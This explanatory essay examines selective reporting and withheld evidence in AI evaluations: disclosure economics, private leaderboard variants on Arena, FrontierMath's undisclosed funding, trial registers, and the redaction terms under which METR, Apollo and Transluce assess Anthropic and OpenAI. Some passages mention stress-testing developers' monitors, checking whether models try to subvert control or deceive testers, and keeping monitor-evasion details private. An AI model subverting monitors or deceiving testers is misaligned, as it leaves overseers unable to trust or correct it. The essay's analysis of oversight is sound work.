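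*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to such research and gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Outsiders have to work out what they can infer from the team's choice to publish that trial, because they can't correct for selective reporting by reading the trial more carefully.

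### Why silence can be bad news

In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers can sometimes force sellers to reveal everything by being suspicious. Suppose every supplier of medical software knows its own score on a standard test, and all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If no supplier publishes, a buyer will guess that each scored 50, so suppliers that scored more than 50 gain by publishing. Once they have, the buyer knows that the silent ones scored below 50 and guesses 25, so the suppliers above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a supplier with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

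*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check them or because the law punishes lies. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

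Some AI evaluations come close to meeting these conditions. If a developer has published scores on a well-known benchmark for five models in a row but not for the sixth, readers can reasonably suspect that the sixth did badly. But unravelling is far from universal. One of the main topics of *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), is why sellers don't disclose voluntarily.

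### When nobody knows whether there was a test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. A manager with no news can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and look the same.

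The software example shows how much difference this makes. Let q be the probability that a supplier has a test result, and t the score below which suppliers hide their results. The silent suppliers are then a mixture of untested ones, whose average quality is 50, and tested ones with scores between 0 and t, whose average is t/2. A supplier that scored exactly t must gain nothing either way, so the buyer's guess about silent suppliers has to equal t:

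t = [50(1 − q) + (qt/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + qt/100]

| Chance that a supplier has a result | Scores that suppliers hide | Share of silent suppliers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

If half the suppliers have results, a supplier with a score of 40 can hide it and lose very little, because buyers still think fairly well of silent suppliers. Even if 90% have results, nearly a quarter of those suppliers hide them. Untested suppliers suffer too, because buyers in that case rate them at 24 when their average quality is 50.

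AI developers can test a model in-house without anyone outside knowing, so outsiders can rarely estimate q. The hospital can ask the company, in writing, whether anyone else has tested the software and what they found. A company with no other results can easily say so. If it refuses to answer, the hospital learns more than it would from the company's silence had it not asked. If the company lies, the hospital may have a legal claim.

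### Shopping for an evaluator

A supplier with a poor system can also look for a laboratory that will pass it. Suppose a typical laboratory passes 90% of good systems and 20% of poor ones. A pass is fairly good evidence that a system is good. But if the supplier can try five laboratories and publish one pass, a poor system has a 67% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the laboratories make their mistakes independently. A good system is almost certain to get one. The published pass is therefore much weaker evidence, even if every laboratory was honest.

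A client can spend even less by asking several evaluators for an early opinion and hiring the most favourable. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to limit a similar practice in credit rating by having agencies collect a fee for their initial review even if they didn't get the job. This gives agencies less reason to flatter a possible client, but the client can still choose the most favourable one.

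Suppliers may also prefer tests that reveal little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz studied sellers who choose which test to take and whether to disclose the result. They concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

The evaluator may also want to reveal little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. To see why, consider a simplified example in which products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, every value is equally likely, and only the supplier knows its own product's value. If the certifier publishes exact values, suppliers of poor products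 won't pay for a certificate. The certifier then earns the most by charging $25, which half the suppliers will pay, for an average of $12.50 per supplier.

If the certifier instead gives every supplier the same certificate, buyers will pay $50 for a certified product, because that is the average value. They will assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, since every other supplier has one. Each supplier is therefore willing to pay up to $50 for a certificate, even though buyers learn almost nothing from it.

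Some real certifiers behave a little like this. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which typically keeps exact test results confidential when it issues a pass. It also contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a home product met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives the product's energy use and expected cost.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that his model assumes suppliers can't change their product's quality. If they can, a certifier has to reveal more, because otherwise suppliers have no reason to invest in a better product. The model is also a better fit for evaluators that depend on fees than for those that don't. METR, which had no certificate to sell, published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6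 Sol, along with its doubts about them. When an evaluator that charges suppliers publishes only a pass, the hospital should ask for the score and the pass mark.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

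Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased models on the leaderboard under invented names and published only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating because their own model seemed to appear in too few votes. They analysed about 2 million votes and the leaderboard's records for 243 public models from 42 developers.

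The site had removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so the counts may contain a few errors, and the researchers could easily have missed some variants.

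After testing its 27 variants, Meta put one model on the public leaderboard, where it took second place. That model wasn't the version of Llama 4 that people could download. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What the best of 27 is worth

Choosing the highest of many scores produces an advantage even if all the models are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true score and each measured score differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations, the probability that all 27 are is Φ(x)^27, which equals one half when x is about 1.95. The median of the largest error is therefore about 1.95 standard deviations. Its average is slightly higher, so the top-scoring variant is expected to score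 about 2.0 standard deviations above its true level.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the noise on Arena has a standard deviation of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equal variants would therefore score about 2.0 standard deviations, or 13 points, too high on average, enough to make it seem to win about 52% of votes against an equal model. Their formula uses √(2 ln 27), or about 2.6, instead of 2.0, but this approximation is too high for so few variants.

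To see the effect in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

The effect is larger when the variants differ in quality, as real ones usually do. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation. One is about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and the other is about 50 points from testing 20. The gain depends mostly on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume.

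It also matters how much of the gain is noise. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 27 will then score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points are real, because the developer has found a variant that voters do prefer, and the other 4 or so are noise. The published score therefore overstates how much Arena's voters like the model by only about 4 points. But a rival developer that tested only one variant had no chance to make the same choice, so the ranking is a poor guide to which of them builds better models.

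What voters like may also differ from what a buyer needs. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Private testing gives developers more Arena questions, so it can help them train for the leaderboard as well as choose the best variant.

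### The operator's reply

Arena rejected much of this in *Our response*. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not human voters. Arena estimated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

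The operator's figure of 11 points for equally good variants is close to the calculation above, which would give about 14 points for 50 variants. The operator is also right that new votes remove the error, because the luck that helped the published model win its place doesn't carry over to votes cast afterwards.

The operator's answer about the identical copies is less convincing. It said the difference between the two scores was statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers agree, but they object that a developer could publish the luckier score. Willison was disappointed that the operator's first public replies didn't address the unpublished scores, which he thought would have helped people judge how well the developers were doing.

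Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adopts neither proposal. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A buyer should wait for that mark to disappear before relying on the score. Even then, the buyer won't know how many variants the developer tried.

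### Who commissioned FrontierMath

Outsiders may also learn late who commissioned a test and who had seen the answers. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

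Epoch AI named OpenAI as a funder of FrontierMath around the time of the o3 announcement, but explained the rest of the arrangement only the following month, after public criticism. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Its contract had required OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI had asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

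Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, they had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep them secret. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics student, as saying that six significant contributors had been unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them told her they weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told contributors more, since the contract hadn't prevented it from saying that an AI company was the sponsor.

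None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the 25% was wrong. But a reader in December 2024 would probably have believed that OpenAI had never seen the problems, and so trusted the score too much. A missing score can make readers suspicious, but these missing facts could not, because readers had no reason to think that a customer existed. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the outset, and its *Our funding* page lists donors with dates and amounts. A reader of any benchmark should check who owns the questions and who has the answers, as well as who paid.

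### A register of evaluations

The main proposed remedy is a public register. Before running a test, the evaluator records there which system it will test, what it will measure, and how it will judge the result. The entry stays there even if no report appears, so outsiders know that a result should exist and can treat its absence as bad news, as in Milgrom's model.

AI researchers have only begun to do this. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publishing venues don't require researchers to register experiments in advance, and argues that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences at least require authors to disclose whether they registered a study and to justify it if they didn't. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly checks whether benchmark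 developers published a dated plan before they built the test, stating the claims the test would support and the rules for choosing its tasks.

Medicine has much more experience with registers. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. We would expect such a drop if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the results. But standard treatment had also improved, which would make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit,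 so registration may not explain the whole change.

Registration also works badly when nobody checks the entries. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials had published a different main outcome from the one they had registered. Researchers are now building software such as *RegCheck* (2026) to compare registrations with papers. Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that results appear. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied trials covered by an American law with a one-year reporting deadline. They found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%.

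A register would probably help less with AI evaluations than with clinical trials unless it also covered developers' in-house tests. Clinical trials take months and involve hospitals and patients, so they are hard to run secretly. But a developer can test a model in an afternoon and register an outside laboratory's evaluation only after seeing that the model passes. Even if the laboratory followed its registered plan exactly, readers would see only a test that the developer already knew the model would pass.

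Registers kept by the evaluators would be harder to get around in this way. If every laboratory listed the systems it had agreed to test, the hospital could discover that the company had hired four laboratories, though not what the company had found on its own. Arena could also publish the number of private variants behind each score without revealing anything else about them. If the variants are equally good, the best score is expected to be too high by about 0.6 standard deviations with 2 variants, 1.5 with 10 and 2.0 with 27, so a reader who knew the number could estimate how much to subtract.

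## Reading a report whose evidence is withheld

A published report can leave out the evidence for its conclusions. Suppose the laboratory writes that it reviewed the company's confidential records of past faults and considers the company good at fixing them. The hospital can read this conclusion but not the records. It can't ask its own pharmacist to look at them, and it can't tell whether the laboratory read 400 fault reports or 4.

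In many evaluations of the most advanced AI systems, a developer now shows an evaluator information that it doesn't want competitors or criminals to have, and the evaluator tells the public what it concluded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. If evaluators refused such arrangements, they would often have to rely on public information, which may be very limited on questions such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving.

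### Stated facts and private facts

Buck classifies reports by whether their conclusions rely on facts that the reports don't state. If an evaluator publishes a fact that readers can't check, such as that a model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, readers have to believe that the evaluator isn't lying. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for publishing only that "based on private facts, things look ok". He doesn't mean the term as a criticism and expects to replace it.

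When an evaluator states a fact, the reader trusts it to have run the test properly and reported the result truthfully. The reader can still decide what follows from that result, since 12 of 50 may alarm a bank and hardly matter to a clinic. If the evaluator gives only a conclusion drawn from private facts, the reader also trusts it to have picked out the facts that matter, weighed them sensibly and used a standard of "ok" that the reader would accept. Nobody outside can repeat those steps, so an honest mistake in them can go unnoticed for a long time. The evaluator's judgement therefore matters at least as much in this kind of report as its honesty, which is what people tend to ask about.

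The secrets may belong to the developer or to the evaluator. Buck says METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk involved the developer's secrets. He says tests of dangerous capabilities involve the evaluator's, presumably because evaluators keep their questions and methods private so that nobody can train on them or misuse them. Some evaluations need few secrets or none. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, withheld some information about which company a fact came from, but Buck considers this only a slight case of secrecy.

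### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and criticised the evidence in the one on Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data that the public hasn't seen. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

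The public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

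Anthropic's public wording may well have been true, but someone who read only that version could easily have assumed the margin was comfortable and had no way to discover how narrow it was. An evaluator that has read both versions can warn the public about such a difference without publishing the private version, and this seems to be one of the best uses of private access.

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data about training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.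 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that this table, or a note in the text, covers every redaction important to its conclusions. It also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

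These redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the private scores raised the estimate by only about 0.2. A sceptical reader can challenge the estimate with other figures METR published, which include a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other methods of analysis and a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

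Readers are much less able to assess METR's other conclusions. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also has little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles, because its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment.

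METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Redactions do the most damage when the people who have seen the evidence can't agree on what it means, because an economist or engineer elsewhere might well interpret it better if they could see it. A second expert could do little more than confirm a plain fact, such as a thermometer reading. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

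Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The argument about risk is serious, but the same redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's profits, so an outsider can't tell how many redactions Anthropic would have made for the public's sake alone.

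McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this adds little confirmation because he and METR had access to the same data. The finding doesn't clearly go against Anthropic's interests either. Evidence of rapid progress could support its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down, and it could help the company sell shares to the public, which it is preparing to do.

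### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

An earlier pilot assessment at OpenAI gave readers less information than METR's November study, whose readers at least knew that a lot was missing. METR and Redwood Research carried out the pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and wrote a 61-page internal report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later OpenAI statement about a recent exercise, apparently the same pilot, in which METR stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, the systems that check AI agents for misbehaviour. The statement also mentions a preliminary agreement for another assessment of this kind.

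There are good reasons to keep most of such a report private. A detailed account of how to get past a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model trained on it. Buck lists an earlier attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors, and security testing in general, as work whose conclusions depend on the company's secrets.

This doesn't explain why the evaluators should need permission to mention a redaction. An evaluator can say that a developer removed a finding, and that the removal makes the public summary look more favourable, without revealing how to defeat a monitor. Under the terms of the pilot, METR and Redwood would have needed OpenAI's agreement to say so.

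A reader can't tell whether the summary is faithful to the 61-page internal report or omits its most important finding. The difference in length isn't suspicious in itself, because internal reports are full of methods and examples that few outsiders need. The internal report may still have made everyone safer if OpenAI used it to fix faults, but the summary alone gives an insurer or a customer only weak evidence that it did so.

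METR staff also took part that summer in a separate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could be frank about the limits of that work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site. They wrote that the volume of material meant they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Without that admission, most readers would have assumed that a person had read the evidence.

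### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

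Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. The company worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share those details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The METR team also can't share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

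Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better for readers than the November study's, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. McCandlish describes that study as separate from the embedded programme, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact.

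Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the third. Second-tier evaluators get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. If a first-tier review never appears, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic blocked it, so they can't treat a lack of critical reviews as reassuring. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

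Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### OpenAI's terms

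OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

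Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI asked them to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

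UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Even within those limits, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, which will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This should discourage people at OpenAI from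 requesting the least defensible redactions, because they know the committee can see what was removed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
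| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | Only researchers whom OpenAI approved in advance |
| What the developer may remove | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
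| What the evaluator may say about limits | It may publicly question a redaction | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess | It may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will sample checkpoints and records from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

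Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and outsiders would be unwise to treat Goodfire's publications as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

### Attestation and delay

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce's published terms don't mention attestation.

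The rule has some advantages for readers, because employees can be wrong or out of date, and an attestation commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark doesn't. OpenAI can't blame a false attestation on a misunderstood conversation. But the company also controls the wording of a fact that may embarrass it, and might attest, for example, that the monitor had "reduced coverage during maintenance". Readers should treat an attested fact in Apollo's reports as OpenAI's testimony, because Apollo could not confirm it alone.

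A refusal is harder to interpret, since OpenAI might decline because the engineer was mistaken, the fact is a trade secret, or the fact is damaging. One refusal among twenty requests would mean little. But if OpenAI refused most requests about one subject, such as internal use, readers would have reason to doubt any reassuring conclusion on that subject.

An evaluator also needs to publish while its findings are still useful. OpenAI has the right to review Transluce's report before release and request redactions, and Transluce's terms set no deadline for this review. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) found no announced date for Apollo's final report. METR's study of Anthropic appeared a week after its team finished work there, so even a heavily redacted report can come out quickly. In October METR proposed that developers guarantee timely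 publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about limits on access. Researchers may still learn something from a report that comes out after the developer has replaced the model, but it will be too late for a customer who had to decide whether to use that model.

### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, as described in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who made the commitment. Critics soon complained that the November terms didn't meet it.

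Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks outsiders need to talk to employees because employees can tell them what the outsiders have overlooked.

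OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and have a way to obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

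This reply gives reasons to expect better terms later, and perhaps to think the present terms are adequate for the task. It doesn't show that the present terms are employee-like, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

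The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, a head of research at Apollo, publicly accused OpenAI of not giving its assessors the access it had promised, according to an Infobae article relaying a TechCrunch report. He said OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the assessors have access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo can request more. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

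Outsiders can work out how narrow access would affect Apollo's four claims, even though they can't settle who is right. One clear example would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo might find one in a small sample. To support the claim, Apollo would have to check almost everywhere an attempt could have happened. With access to only part of one training run, Apollo could therefore publish convincing bad news but not very convincing good news. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

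Evaluators disagree about how to mark a developer that discloses too little. Buck explains that if they give their best guess, a developer with surprisingly bad results gets a better mark by hiding them. If they mark the developer down for secrecy, readers can't treat the mark as the evaluator's best guess, and the developer can tell people that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible. An evaluator could avoid the problem by giving its best guess and separately reporting what it asked for and didn't get, as Transluce intends to do with its requests.

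OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three employees that autumn also affects how much assessors can learn from talking to staff. If the three broke rules on sensitive information, as OpenAI maintains, a list of authorised staff at least clarifies who may say what. If two of them are right that they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, anyone not on the list has a strong reason to keep quiet. Those on the list know that OpenAI chose them and that someone has to log their formal conversations with Apollo. On either account, a report that records no concerns from employees is only weak evidence that they had none.

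### What a redaction tells the reader

A developer can keep a fact from the evaluator or only from the reader. METR hasn't seen Anthropic's model architecture, so it can't allow for what it would have learned from it. But METR did see the evidence that Anthropic cut from the November study, and took it into account. If the evidence for a conclusion such as "the risk is low" is blacked out, but the developer couldn't change the conclusion, the reader has no special reason to think the risk is higher. The reader should still be less certain of the conclusion, because nobody else can check the evaluator's reasoning. An evaluation that a developer never published is different, because any bad news in it may not have been reflected in any public conclusion.

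When an evaluator is allowed to describe the effect of redactions, readers can also learn from the redactions it doesn't mention. METR says that it has described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR can ignore any others. Where METR reports that a conclusion depends on missing evidence, the reader has little to rely on except METR's judgement, so it matters how good that judgement has been on similar questions. Readers would learn even more if evaluators could say whether the missing evidence made them more or less worried.

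The developer's stated reason for withholding evidence can also help readers infer what is missing. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If this is accurate, the missing evidence probably includes methods that a competitor could copy, which fits METR's finding that the acceleration is real. OpenAI promised Apollo not to remove facts merely because they were unfavourable, but such a promise offers limited protection. A detail about how training led a model to deceive its testers would be both unfavourable and confidential, so OpenAI could remove it without breaking the promise.

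Readers can infer less from an omission required by a fixed rule than from a decision to withhold a particular passage. For example, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the absence of those results isn't evidence that the models did well or badly.

When evaluators aren't allowed to mention redactions, readers don't know which reports have gaps. Suppose 100 reports conclude that some risk is low, and 20 of these conclusions rest mainly on evidence that the developer removed. Readers who are told which 20 can be careful with those and use the other 80 normally. Without that disclosure, readers have to treat each report as having a one-in-five chance of resting mainly on evidence that no outsider can examine, so careful developers lose credibility along with secretive ones.

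A reader who can't see a report's evidence should find out whether the evaluator usually includes a statement about redactions. METR put one at the top of both its November publications, so if a later METR report lacks one, the reader has a reason to ask METR about the terms it worked under. In a document like the summary of the OpenAI pilot, the reader can accept any specific fact that METR and Redwood state in their own names, but should not infer that they found nothing worse, because they would have needed OpenAI's permission to say that something was missing.

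## Relying on a certificate, a label or another government's test

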